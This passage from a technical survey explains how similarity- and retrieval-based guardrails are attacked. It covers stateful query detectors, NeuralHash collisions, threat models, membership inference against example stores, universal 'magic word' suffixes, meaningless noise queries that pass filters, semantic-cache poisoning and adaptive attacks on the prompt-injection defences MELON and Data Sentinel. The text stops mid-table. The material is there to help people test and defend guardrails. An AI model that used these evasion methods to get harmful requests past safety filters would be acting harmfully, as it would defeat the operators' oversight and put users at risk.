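An attacker with black-box access to an image classifier can't compute a gradient, but can estimate one by sending many slightly different copies of an image and comparing the outputs. A stateful defence tries to detect such copies. It encodes each incoming query as a list of numbers or a short code, compares the encoding with those of past queries, and stores it. If the distance to the nearest past queries is below a threshold, the defence rejects the query or bans the account. Otherwise the classifier answers.

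Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested four of these defences against an attacker who didn't know which defence was in place, or whether there was one. But the attacker could tell from each rejection that two queries were too similar, and so used some queries to find out how far apart they had to be to avoid rejection. The attacker then ran a known attack with its queries spaced at about that distance.

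The table shows results for the three defences that reject queries. The first two rows cover small colour photographs, and the third covers malware.

| Defence | Whose queries it compares | Best standard attack | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | All users' | 0% | 99% |
| PIHA | All users' | 29% | 99% |
| IIoT-SDA | One account's | 91% | 100% |

The rise in attack success from almost 0% to almost 100% is the result for Blacklight, the strongest of the three defences. No standard attack beat it on any of three image datasets, but the best of the adapted attacks succeeded 99% of the time on the dataset of small photographs and 100% of the time on the other two.

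Some adapted attacks on Blacklight did much worse, and three of the six had success rates of 50% or less on ImageNet, but an attacker can pick whichever works best. Feng and colleagues estimate that getting past a defence added from less than $1 to about $18 in query fees per adversarial example.

The fourth defence, OSD, bans an account when its queries are too similar. The attacker opened new accounts, and the two fastest attacks needed only two or three on average.

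Feng and colleagues also tried to repair Blacklight. A stricter threshold raised its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million ordinary images, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with PIHA, the best attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

A defence could also hide its rejections, for instance by returning misleading answers. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, got past Blacklight without using its rejections. Their own stateful defence, which adjusts itself during an attack, fully withstood the attack by Feng and colleagues. They still expect attackers who also adapt to get past such defences.

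### Why a stricter threshold costs false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put the trade-off into mathematical form. Let E be the encoder and τ the threshold. Let x, x₁ and x₂ be ordinary queries, and let δ be the change an attacker makes to x. Then

detection rate = P(‖E(x) − E(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ)

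false alarm rate = P(‖E(x₁) − E(x₂)‖ ≤ τ)

Both rates depend on the same τ, so raising it to catch more attacks can only keep false alarms the same or increase them.

Hooda and colleagues also derive a ceiling on detection. Suppose the encoder multiplies every distance by at least K_L and at most K_U. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary queries, and f the false alarm rate. Few pairs of queries can be much further apart than the average, so a large τ would flag most ordinary pairs. This limits τ to at most K_U · M / (1 − f). The defence also misses any change larger than τ / K_L. Together these give

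detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − f))

The ceiling drops when the operator accepts fewer false alarms or the attacker makes larger changes. But it is loose. It falls well below 1 only if the attacker's changes are at least about as large as the distance between two unrelated queries, and most attacks make far smaller changes.

The measurements are therefore more informative than the formula. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on two image collections, using up to a million images to estimate the false alarm rate. Detecting more attacks always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened when the attacker made larger changes.

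### Stateful defences for language models

Ordinary users rarely send an image classifier hundreds of near-identical photos, but they often ask a chatbot similar questions. A stateful defence for an LLM therefore has to judge whether a group of similar queries is harmful, not just whether the queries are similar.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that use similarity search alongside a classifier that checks each query separately. The defence embeds each query and clusters it with similar queries from all users. Once a cluster is large enough, an LLM reads a sample and decides whether to block the whole cluster.

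The attacker could see only whether each query was blocked, and could spread queries over many accounts. Sabolić and colleagues tested 35 harmful requests, most of them chosen because they were hard to get past the classifier. The clustering reduced the success rate of one existing automated attack from 77% to 0%, and of another from 80% to 9%.

Sabolić and colleagues adapted attacks to target different tasks within the defence, such as grouping related queries and judging the groups correctly. These attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time, where success means that the defence let the request through, whether or not a chatbot would have answered it. One attack, which relied on predicting how the defence would group queries, succeeded 97% of the time when the attacker had the defender's own encoder and 89% to 91% of the time with other encoders.

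Even without an attack, the clustering raised the share of harmless queries blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. An attacker who sent about 0.1% of the traffic could roughly double the 3.5% rate. Sabolić and colleagues built the defences by giving written instructions to general-purpose models, so models trained for the task might do better. They also note that defences that link queries in some other way may not have the same weaknesses.

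### Apple's hidden list

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users upload to iCloud. The system used NeuralHash, a perceptual hash, which is a short code designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. NeuralHash first turns an image into an embedding of 128 numbers. It then divides the space of embeddings with 96 planes and records, as a 0 or a 1, which side of each plane the embedding lies on. The system would compare the resulting 96-bit code with a list of codes for known images, which Apple planned to store on users' devices only in encrypted form.

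The list was secret, but on 18 August, Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, reported that someone had extracted the encoder from an earlier version of the iPhone's software. People had also found a first collision, two different images with the same code. A day later, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of ImageNet photos whose codes matched without any manipulation. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so random codes would practically never match in a collection the size of ImageNet. The number of possible codes, or the length of an embedding, therefore doesn't show how hard collisions are to find.

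Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tested how often an attacker could force a collision. They had extracted the encoder from a Mac but didn't have Apple's list of codes, so they made a substitute list from 20,580 photos of dogs. They then tried to alter each of 10,000 unrelated images to match the nearest code on this list. This worked for about 91% of the images, and the changes were often hardly noticeable. An attacker on the real system would still need to learn at least some of the codes on Apple's list.

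Later attackers didn't need the encoder's internals. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found collisions in NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA with black-box access.

Apple replied that it had expected collisions. According to press reports quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), Apple's servers would check each match with a second, unpublished hash before any person saw it, and an account would need more than 30 matches to raise an alert. An image altered to cause a false match in NeuralHash would probably not match under the second hash.

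Apple's second hash has an advantage over the combination of Blacklight and PIHA, which failed, because it would run on a server where the attacker couldn't see its verdict and adjust to it. With Blacklight and PIHA, the attacker saw the combined verdict after each query and could adjust to both defences at once. A guardrail can rarely hide its verdict, because users notice when it blocks them.

### What changes when the stored items are text

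Most of these attacks moved an image in tiny steps, which text doesn't allow, so the attacker's search is harder but not impossible. Feng and colleagues ran a small test on film reviews, using an attack that swaps words for synonyms until a classifier misjudges the review. Blacklight cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, but an adapted version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time, changing 20% of the words on average.

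In the image studies, an attack with such visible changes would usually count as a failure, but an attacker facing a guardrail doesn't need to hide the changes. The success rates for images therefore can't be used to estimate those for text, which could be higher or lower.

The image results are most relevant to guardrails that use a similarity threshold or a vote, because the neighbours alone determine the verdict, as in the defence by Dubey and colleagues. A verdict model that also reads the query is a further obstacle, but the defence that Sabolić and colleagues tested also had an LLM that read the grouped queries, and one of their attacks succeeded by misleading it. A tester therefore has to attack the search and the verdict model together.

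A stateful defence also differs from most guardrails in that it stores users' queries, including the attacker's own. An outside attacker has less influence over a store that developers fill themselves, as in Class-RAG, than over the stores of ADRAG and GuardrailAgent, which take in material from users or the web.

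## What should the attacker be assumed to know and control?

An attacker who has downloaded a guardrail's encoder can plan attacks that an ordinary user can't, and one who can write to the example store can attack in further ways. A test result therefore applies only to attackers with the knowledge and access that the tester assumed. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, say that a threat model typically covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove.

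Attackers usually want to get a harmful request past the guardrail, though some may want to make it block other people's harmless requests. To get a harmful request through, the attacker can reword it freely, as long as the chatbot still gives the harmful answer. Carlini and colleagues describe the same situation for malware, where the attacker can change a program freely as long as it still does its damage.

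### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Petitcolas adds, more generally, that any secret may get out, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

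The principle doesn't oblige anyone to publish a design. It tells designers and testers what to assume.

Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. A tester should assume that attackers know how the defence works, even if they can only send queries. The defender may keep a small amount of information secret, as long as it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it with queries. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed list of random numbers added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the list by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

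### Can a hidden example store serve as the key?

A guardrail's operator could publish the design and keep only the example store secret. To work like a key, the store would have to be hard to guess and easy to replace, and it would have to stay secret while the guardrail is in use.

A retrieval store is much easier to guess than a random 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An approximate guess at the store's contents can also be good enough, while a key with one wrong bit is useless. *RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) describes a jailbreak defence whose store consists of known jailbreak templates. GuardrailAgent copies public datasets. Membrane's code and the data used to fill its store are public, so anyone can build a similar one. Sometimes attackers don't need to guess, because they can produce embedding collisions without seeing the store, as the next section explains.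 A store built from an operator's private incident reports would be harder to guess, though it would still have to cover the usual kinds of harm.

A leaked retrieval store is harder to replace than a leaked key. An operator can replace a key in seconds because one random key works as well as another, but store entries are useful only for the information about harm they contain. Class-RAG's 7,050 entries came from about 61,000 labelled prompts, and *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a store that started with 50,000 harmful prompts. Replacing such a store means collecting and labelling new material. The new entries would also have to cover the same threats, so many existing attacks would probably still work.

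The encoder is easier to replace, since the operator only has to recompute the entries' embeddings. But if an attacker has narrowed the choice to 100 public encoders, keeping the encoder secret adds less than 7 bits of security.

The exact wording of the prompt is the one secret in RePD that is easy to replace. The prompt shows the LLM how to separate a harmful question from the template around it. Wang and colleagues recognised that attackers could adapt to a fixed prompt, so RePD swaps some of the prompt's words for random near-synonyms on every query. The stored templates stay the same.

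If a guardrail blocks every query that is similar enough to a stored attack, an attacker learns from each block that at least one entry lies within the similarity threshold. The attacks on Blacklight used rejections in much this way. When a verdict model makes the decision, the attacker learns less about the store from each label, but researchers have extracted information from similar systems through membership inference, which tests whether a system uses a particular text.

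*Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied LLMs whose prompts contained a few labelled examples. One of its attacks works even when the model can reply only with a label from a fixed list. The attack infers whether a text is among the examples by measuring how much persuasion the model needs before it mislabels that text. With LLaMA, the attack's accuracy advantage over random guessing was above 95% on two datasets.

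Those prompts contained the same examples every time. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) reports that retrieval increases the risk. If a system chose 4 of 7,050 entries at random, each entry would have about a 0.06% chance of appearing in the prompt. If it retrieves the nearest entries, an attacker who sends a stored text, or a paraphrase of it, will very likely bring that text into the prompt. Kulkarni and colleagues could then often detect the text from the system's answers, although a defence they adapted substantially reduced the leakage from one of their two attacks. The attack in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025), on a different kind of retrieval system, needed only 30 natural-sounding queries per document,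 at a cost of less than $0.02.

The last two studies relied on written answers, whereas most guardrails return only a label. The attack by Wen and colleagues works with labels, but they tested it on prompts with fixed examples. The evidence that a guardrail's store would leak is therefore indirect. There is more direct evidence that attackers can approximate a hidden policy from outside. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this for three commercial chatbots.

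The retrieval store is a poor secret to rely on for security, mainly because it is hard to replace and often easy to approximate. Keeping it private may still slow attackers down, but testers should also evaluate the guardrail against an attacker who has a copy.

### What an attacker may know, observe and change

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" are too coarse for a guardrail with a retrieval step. For example, an attacker may have the exact encoder but know nothing about the verdict model. The table lists the items separately so that a tester can say which ones the attacker had.

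| | Item | Use to an attacker | How an attacker might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Know** | Encoder | Measuring distances without sending queries | A paper, or trying common public encoders |
| | Similarity measure | Ranking entries as the guardrail does | A paper or default settings |
| | k | Working out how many retrieved entries to influence | A paper or default settings |
| | Threshold | Knowing how far a query must move | Default settings or repeated queries |
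| | Store contents | Predicting what a query will retrieve | Public datasets, a leak or an insider |
| | Verdict prompt | Wording a query to sway the verdict model | Open-source code or an insider |
| **Observe** | Label | Learning whether an attempt worked | Any account |
| | Score | Learning how close a failed attempt came | An interface that returns scores, or a local copy |
| | Retrieved entries | Reading part of the store directly | Debugging output or a local copy |
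| | Refusal message | Telling a guardrail's block from the chatbot's own refusal | Any account |
| **Change** | Own query | Moving the embedding and addressing the verdict model | Any account |
| | Reported examples | Influencing future entries | A report button or a public dataset |
| | Store entries | Adding, relabelling or deleting examples | Access to the database |

Whether the attacker sees a score is particularly important. Nasr and colleagues treat access to scores and access to final outputs as separate settings. They note that their search attack would be close to a random search if it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, because it couldn't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Hiding scores makes the attacker's work harder, but an attacker with a local copy can get scores from that copy.

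### Five attacker profiles

Testing every combination of these items would be impractical, but five attacker profiles cover the most realistic routes. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, all five attackers know that the guardrail exists and how guardrails of its type work.

| Profile | Further knowledge | Observes | Changes | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | None | Label, refusal message | Own query | An account |
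| User with the encoder | Encoder, similarity measure, probably k | Label, refusal message | Own query | A public encoder |
| User with a copy | Code, default settings, verdict prompt, any store supplied with the product | Everything on the copy; label and refusal message on the real system | Own query | An open-source product |
| Contributor | None | Label, refusal message, and how labels change over time | Own query, reported examples | User reports or public datasets |
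| Insider | Everything | Everything | Own query, reported examples, store entries | A job or a stolen password |

A user who has the guardrail's encoder is a realistic attacker because developers tend to use published encoders and name them, as with Class-RAG. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) describes an image guardrail that retrieves past cases with two other published encoders, CLIP for images and Contriever for text.

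**User with a copy.** An attacker who wants to practise on a copy of the guardrail has to know which product the target runs. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that identifies a guardrail from outside, using prompts made to trigger that particular one. The test distinguished four open-source guardrails perfectly in several scenarios. It can recognise only guardrails for which the attacker has prepared prompts, so a custom-built one would be harder to identify. Even an open-source guardrail will differ from the attacker's copy if the operator has added private entries to its retrieval store.

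A **contributor** can influence the contents of the retrieval store but may know less about the guardrail than an attacker who has a copy of it. The same attacker can be both, so testers of an open-source guardrail that accepts user reports should assume the attacker has a copy and also files reports.

Some insiders can read the store but not write to it. A tester should treat read and write access separately, because read access only helps an insider craft better queries, while write access lets them change the guardrail itself.

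The table omits attackers who don't know that a guardrail exists. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying them, since resisting such an attacker gives no evidence of how a guardrail will fare against later attacks. Carlini and Wagner included one in a 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even against it. They later regretted not making that purpose clear and asked other researchers not to cite the study in support of such tests.

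### How much does knowledge of the defence add?

Two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked rely on information hidden from the attacker. Both defend against prompt injection, and neither searches an example store, but they give some idea of how much protection secrecy adds.

One of them, MELON, protects an agent that reads untrusted material such as emails. It runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON flags it. The design assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the second run.

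With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, a standard attack template succeeded against MELON 23% of the time. The search attack, with no knowledge of the defence, succeeded 76% of the time because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave it full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it soon began searching specifically for such injections, and its success rate rose to 95%. The rate was 100% against the same agent with no defence.

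Replacing the static attack with a search raised the attack success rate by 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the defence raised it by another 19. A developer who tested only with uninformed searches would have seen that MELON was weak but overestimated its remaining protection, because 24% of attacks failed in the uninformed test and 5% in the informed one.

These rates cover one defence and one agent across 80 scenarios, so the 19 points amount to about 15 scenarios. They measure how much an attacker gains from knowing a design. Knowing the contents of an example store could help more or less.

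The other defence, Data Sentinel, gives a detector model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the input. If the detector doesn't repeat the word, the input has presumably taken control of it, so Data Sentinel flags the input. Its developers reported almost no missed attacks. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce inputs that made the protected model do the attacker's task instead of its own. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence, and the inputs got past the detector every time. These inputs redefined the task in a way that still let the detector repeat the secret word, so the attack text didn't need to contain it.

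This result is weaker evidence about the value of secrecy than the MELON result, because the attacker was well informed. The attacker model had the paper's methods section, and its training score depended partly on how likely the detector was to repeat the secret word. An outsider wouldn't get that feedback, and Nasr and colleagues report no uninformed attack for comparison.

### Are white-box tests unrealistically harsh?

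Few real attackers will ever have a guardrail's code, store and verdict prompt. An operator might therefore object that a white-box test exaggerates the danger and could lead to rejecting a guardrail that would work well in practice.

A white-box success rate is meant to bound the damage if secrecy fails. The objection is right that it doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed today. The best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack, so good results against strong white-box attacks are also evidence about weaker attackers, but good results against black-box attacks provide little evidence about informed ones.

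Suppose b is the attack success rate while the secret holds, w the rate after it leaks, and p the probability of a leak during the period in question. Then

expected attack success rate = (1 − p) · b + p · w

If b is 5%, w is 90% and p is 10%, the expected rate is 4.5% + 9% = 13.5%. Two-thirds of that risk comes from the leak, which a black-box test can't measure. An operator rarely knows p, but can measure b and w to see how much the guardrail depends on secrecy. A leak matters little if the two rates are close, but if they are far apart, the guardrail's security depends partly on protecting the store, and the operator needs a plan for a leak.

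The bound is reliable only if the white-box attack is strong. If the attack fails because its method is poor, as happened with many image defences, w will be too low.

Testers also use their time better when they know all the defences in detail. Participants in the human contest produced 69 successful injections against MELON without this information, but Nasr and colleagues still recommend that AI companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system.

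### When is a black-box claim legitimate?

An operator can reasonably claim robustness against attackers with limited access if that limit is realistic. A company that runs its guardrail on its own servers, returns only a label and accepts no outside material has good reason to test against ordinary users and users who have the encoder. The same claim would be misleading for an open-source product, because any attacker can download the product.

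The claim should meet four conditions:

- It names each item that the attacker lacks, and explains why attackers are unlikely to get it.
- The test attacker knew everything else, including the design, and adapted to it.
- It states what the attacker could observe and change, and the attack budget.
- It gives the result for an attacker who has the secret, or says plainly that nobody has tested this.

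The claim "robust to black-box attacks" meets none of these requirements. A claim that meets them, with invented numbers, might read: "We tested attackers who knew the design, encoder, k and threshold, but not the store or the verdict prompt. They saw only the label and could send 1,000 queries per request. They got 12 of 200 harmful requests through. When they also knew the store and the verdict prompt, they got 70 through."

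A robustness claim should state the attack budget, because a small budget can hide a weakness. Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have a lot of computing power, and argue that a defence doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

Choi and colleagues' paper on Membrane is a good example of a limited claim. It specifies two attackers who try to poison the store, one through the feedback loop and one by writing entries directly, and says that the study did not test an attacker who also has the verdict model's prompt. Readers can therefore tell which attacks would contradict the results. Carlini and colleagues also ask attackers to respect the stated threat model. They say an attack that goes beyond it may be important but doesn't refute the claim.

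A black-box claim also needs a date, because it stops applying when the operator releases the code, starts returning scores, opens a reporting channel or discovers a leak.

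## Can an attacker control which examples are retrieved?

All five attacker profiles include control over the query, so any attacker can reword it to try to change which examples are retrieved, even if the store stays the same.

An attacker can control which examples are retrieved in two ways. An embedding collision gives a text nearly the same embedding as another text with a different meaning. An evasion keeps a text's harmful meaning but moves its embedding away from the stored attacks it resembles. One query can do both. For example, a harmful request with nearly the same embedding as a cooking question is farther from the stored attacks and closer to the safe examples.

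| Guardrail | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Similarity threshold, store of attacks only | Evasion. The query can land anywhere that is far enough from every stored attack. |
| Vote among safe and unsafe entries | Evasion, plus a collision with harmless text, because the query always has k neighbours and most of the weight must be on safe ones. |
| Verdict model that reads retrieved examples | Evasion, so that the relevant unsafe examples don't appear. The model must then also misjudge the query itself. |
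| Guardrail that only reads text, with a separate search behind it | A collision between harmless-looking text and a harmful query. |

Except in the last case, the attacker can change the query only so much, because it must still get a harmful answer from the chatbot.

Attackers may not need to optimise their prompts to evade detection. Alanova and colleagues tested a similarity filter that missed nearly all the unsafe prompts in a varied collection, though nobody had altered those prompts to evade it. A harmful request placed beyond the encoder's length limit also does not affect the search.

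### How far can a score move?

Suppose an attacker changes a query. Let u be the embedding of the original query, u\* that of the altered one, and a that of a stored entry, all with length 1. Let c be the cosine similarity between u and u\*, which for unit vectors is simply u · u\*. The distance ε between the two queries follows from multiplying out the square:

ε² = ‖u − u\*‖² = u · u − 2(u · u\*) + u\* · u\* = 2 − 2c

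ε = √(2 − 2c)

The entry's score is u · a before the change and u\* · a after it. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|u · a − u\* · a| = |(u − u\*) · a| ≤ ‖u − u\*‖ ‖a‖ = ε

This holds for every entry, including entries the attacker has never seen.

The order of the results depends on the gap between two scores. For entries a and b, the gap changes by (u − u\*) · (a − b), so

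change in the gap ≤ ε ‖a − b‖ ≤ 2ε

The last step holds because two unit vectors are at most 2 apart. If a leads b by more than 2ε, a still leads after the change.

If c = 0.9, then ε = √0.2, or about 0.45, and 2ε is about 0.89. An entry that scored 0.80 can't fall below 0.35. (This limit is loose. The exact range is 0.46 to 0.98, given that all three vectors lie on a sphere.) If a second entry scored 0.60, the gap was 0.20, far less than 0.89, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the first entry still ranks higher. The bound is somewhat tighter if the two entries are similar: with a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are 0.63 apart and the gap can change by at most 0.28, which is still enough to reverse the order. For the bound to guarantee the order of any two entries whose scores were 0.20 apart, c would have to exceed 0.995.

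Getting below a similarity threshold is easier than causing a collision, which has to bring two unrelated texts together. If the threshold is 0.75 and a harmful query scores 0.80 against its nearest stored attack, the attacker only has to lower that score by a little over 0.05. An altered version with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original can do that if its embedding moves in the right direction, although it must also stay below the threshold for all other entries. The bounds allow such a small movement to work, but experiments are needed to find out whether any real text has the required embedding.

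### Unrelated texts that score as similar

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* that such texts are easy to produce with white-box access. They attacked models that judge whether two texts have related meanings, on four tasks: recognising paraphrases, ranking documents, suggesting chat replies, and picking out summary sentences. For each target text, their algorithm used the model's gradient to find a text that contained no words related to the target but that the model scored as highly similar to it. One version produced nonsense, and another used a language model to keep the text fluent.

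The reply task is the closest to a guardrail's search, because one of the models compared embeddings to choose among 20 replies. The nonsense texts ranked first 99.8% of the time and the fluent ones 86.0%. In the paraphrase tests, 97% to 98% of the nonsense texts and 89% to 99% of the fluent ones passed as paraphrases of an unrelated sentence. A separate similarity measure rated the colliding texts as unrelated to their targets.

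Song and colleagues altered the texts being searched or compared, such as documents and candidate replies, while a guardrail's user alters the query. This difference doesn't affect the geometry if the same encoder handles both, because cosine similarity is symmetric. However, the colliding texts contained no working request, so they show that collisions exist in text, but not that a jailbreak can have an embedding like a harmless prompt's.

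### Words that shift the embedding of any text

An attacker would save effort with a suffix that works on every query. In *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found such suffixes by exploiting the uneven distribution of text embeddings, which cluster around a common average even when the texts are unrelated. With the encoder sentence-t5-base, pairs of unrelated encyclopedia entries had an average cosine similarity of 0.71.

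Liang and colleagues looked for "positive" words that push any text towards the average embedding, making it more similar to all other texts, and "negative" words that pull a text away from its own paraphrases. The best negative words cut the similarity between an entry and its simplified version from 0.96 to 0.89 with sentence-t5-base, and from 0.97 to 0.34 with a small language model used as an encoder. Trying every word in the vocabulary took 16 hours on one GPU. Starting with words that lie along the average direction took 13 seconds and didn't require the encoder's gradients.

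They then attacked safeguards built on sentence-t5-base, each a simple classifier that labelled a text harmful or harmless from its embedding. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful text a higher harm score than a random harmless one. The magic words brought the safeguards' AUC close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

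An attacker may not need the exact encoder a safeguard uses, because some words also worked on encoders other than the one used to find them. One word found using sentence-t5-base cut the AUC of safeguards built on a newer, 7-billion-parameter encoder from 0.86–0.88 to 0.43–0.69, depending on the classifier. On another large encoder, the same word cut the AUC from about 0.96 to 0.63–0.70.

The study also gives twelve examples from commercial chatbots in which a request failed without a magic word and succeeded with one. Some of these attacks asked the chatbot to put the word in its answer, to mislead a guardrail that checks outputs. Twelve successes don't establish a success rate, though, and the words may have affected the chatbots themselves rather than a guardrail.

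None of these safeguards searched a store of examples. For a guardrail with a similarity threshold, negative words are more worrying because they help an attack evade detection. A positive word would raise the query's similarity to all text, including the stored attacks, and might get the query blocked. If the guardrail takes a vote among the nearest examples, positive words could make safe and unsafe examples harder to tell apart, but the study did not measure this.

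Liang and colleagues propose a simple repair, which they call renormalisation. The operator computes the average embedding m over many texts, subtracts it from every embedding, and scales the result back to length 1:

new embedding = (E(x) − m) / ‖E(x) − m‖

This removes the common direction that attackers exploit with the positive words. On sentence-t5-base it restored much or all of the lost AUC and also improved the classifiers' results on normal text. Standardisation, which also rescales each number in the embedding by its usual spread, gave little protection. Liang and colleagues suggest that it amplifies the words' effect more than it amplifies differences in meaning.

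Renormalisation takes very little computation, so operators have good reason to try it. But the test used magic words found on the unrepaired embeddings. An attacker who knew about the repair could apply it to a copy of the encoder and search for new magic words. Positive words might be hard to replace, because renormalisation removes the direction they share, but negative words don't depend on that direction in the same way.

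### Noise that retrieves what a real query would

In *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) construct EONs, strings of 64 meaningless fragments such as single letters and letter pairs. Each EON has an embedding close to that of a natural query. A random search changes one fragment at a time and keeps each change that raises the cosine similarity to the natural query. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder, but no access to the store, the retrieval results or a guardrail's decisions.

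Gupta and colleagues then checked whether each EON retrieved what the natural query had retrieved. The table gives the range over three encoders.

| Task | Natural query's top result stays first | Stays in the top five | Average cosine similarity to the natural query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a user's intent | 83–90% | 99% | 0.78–0.91 |
| Choosing a software tool | 69–91% | 95–100% | 0.74–0.93 |
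| Searching an agent's memory | 38–66% | 65–96% | 0.75–0.82 |
| Searching documents | 30–64% | 56–89% | 0.72–0.83 |

Random strings of the same kind kept the top result at most 2.6% of the time. Shuffling an EON's fragments also removed much of the effect, so their order matters as well as which fragments are used. The attack takes little compute. With 50,000 attempted changes per query, 500 queries took 40 to 128 minutes on one GPU, or about 5 to 15 seconds each.

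The top result often stayed the same even though the bounds guarantee almost nothing at these cosine similarities. The bounds describe the worst case, in which the query moves in exactly the direction that lowers the leading entry's similarity and raises its rival's, and most changes don't do this. In the intent task with one encoder, 80% of the EONs were less similar to the top entry than the natural query had been, but that entry still ranked first for 89% of them.

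Gupta and colleagues also tested harmful queries with a guardrail in front of the search. On one collection of harmful questions, the guardrail Qwen3Guard-8B blocked 99% of the natural queries and at most 2% of the EONs. For 66% to 82% of the blocked queries, the EON got past the guardrail and its top result belonged to the same category of harm as the natural query's. With another guardrail, Granite Guardian, the range was 55% to 63%. Matching the category of harm is a looser standard than retrieving the same item.

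The final test used 50 EONs that had passed the guardrail as search queries, in place of sexual captions that it had blocked. The collection held 10,000 images, half of them harmless. The top image was sexual for 45 of the 50 queries. A vision model then described each top image, and the original guardrail flagged 38 of the 50 descriptions.

### What EONs mean for a guardrail that searches

In these experiments, the guardrail detects nothing harmful in the text, while the search behind it uses the embedding and retrieves harmful material. But neither Qwen3Guard nor Granite Guardian searches an example store.

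A guardrail that retrieves examples might block more EONs. If it uses the same encoder as the search system it protects, the EON's embedding lands near that of the harmful query it imitates, so the guardrail may retrieve the same unsafe examples as it would for that query. A similarity threshold or a vote would then often block the EON. A verdict model would receive a meaningless string alongside several examples of harmful requests, and could block or allow it. Gupta and colleagues tested none of these designs.

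Sharing an encoder could even help the guardrail. EONs made for one encoder rarely worked on another. In the four tasks where Gupta and colleagues tested this, they retrieved the same top result as the natural query between 0% and 19% of the time. If the guardrail had its own encoder, the EON would probably retrieve unrelated examples from the guardrail's store and still reach the harmful material.

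An EON is also a poor jailbreak by itself. It contains no readable request, so a chatbot is unlikely to answer it. It is mainly dangerous in systems where the attacker wants the retrieved document, image or tool itself.

### Can a working instruction have a harmless embedding?

To get a harmful request past a vote, an attacker must keep it readable while giving it an embedding like that of harmless text. The closest evidence comes from semantic caches, which store an LLM's answers to save money. When a new question's embedding is similar enough to that of an earlier one, the cache returns the stored answer without running the LLM.

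Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked such caches in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*. They added a suffix to a malicious instruction to bring its embedding close to that of an ordinary question. The LLM carried out the instruction and the cache stored the result. Any user who later asked the ordinary question could receive that result.

The attackers didn't have the target's encoder, so they optimised the suffix on a public one and inferred from response times whether the cache had found a match. In tests with 50 ordinary questions, 83% to 87% matched the planted entry, and 77% to 81% produced an answer that showed the injected behaviour. The instructions therefore still worked even though their embeddings matched harmless questions. On caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, the match rate was 78% to 88%.

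Zhang and colleagues argue that this weakness is built in. A cryptographic hash resists collisions because the smallest change to the input changes the whole output. A semantic cache must instead give similar questions similar keys. A guardrail's search has the same requirement. So did NeuralHash, and people quickly found collisions in it.

Fooling a guardrail is harder than the cache attack in one respect, because the attacker must bring enough safe entries closer than the unsafe ones to win a vote, rather than match a single question. But the attacker can choose any harmless text as a target, which makes the task easier. Most ordinary questions probably lie near some safe entry, so the attacker wouldn't need to know what is in the store. None of the studies here measures how often this works against a guardrail.

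### Which remedies held up against an attacker who knew of them?

Most of the proposed remedies faced only attacks made without them in mind.

| Remedy | Did the attacker adapt to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
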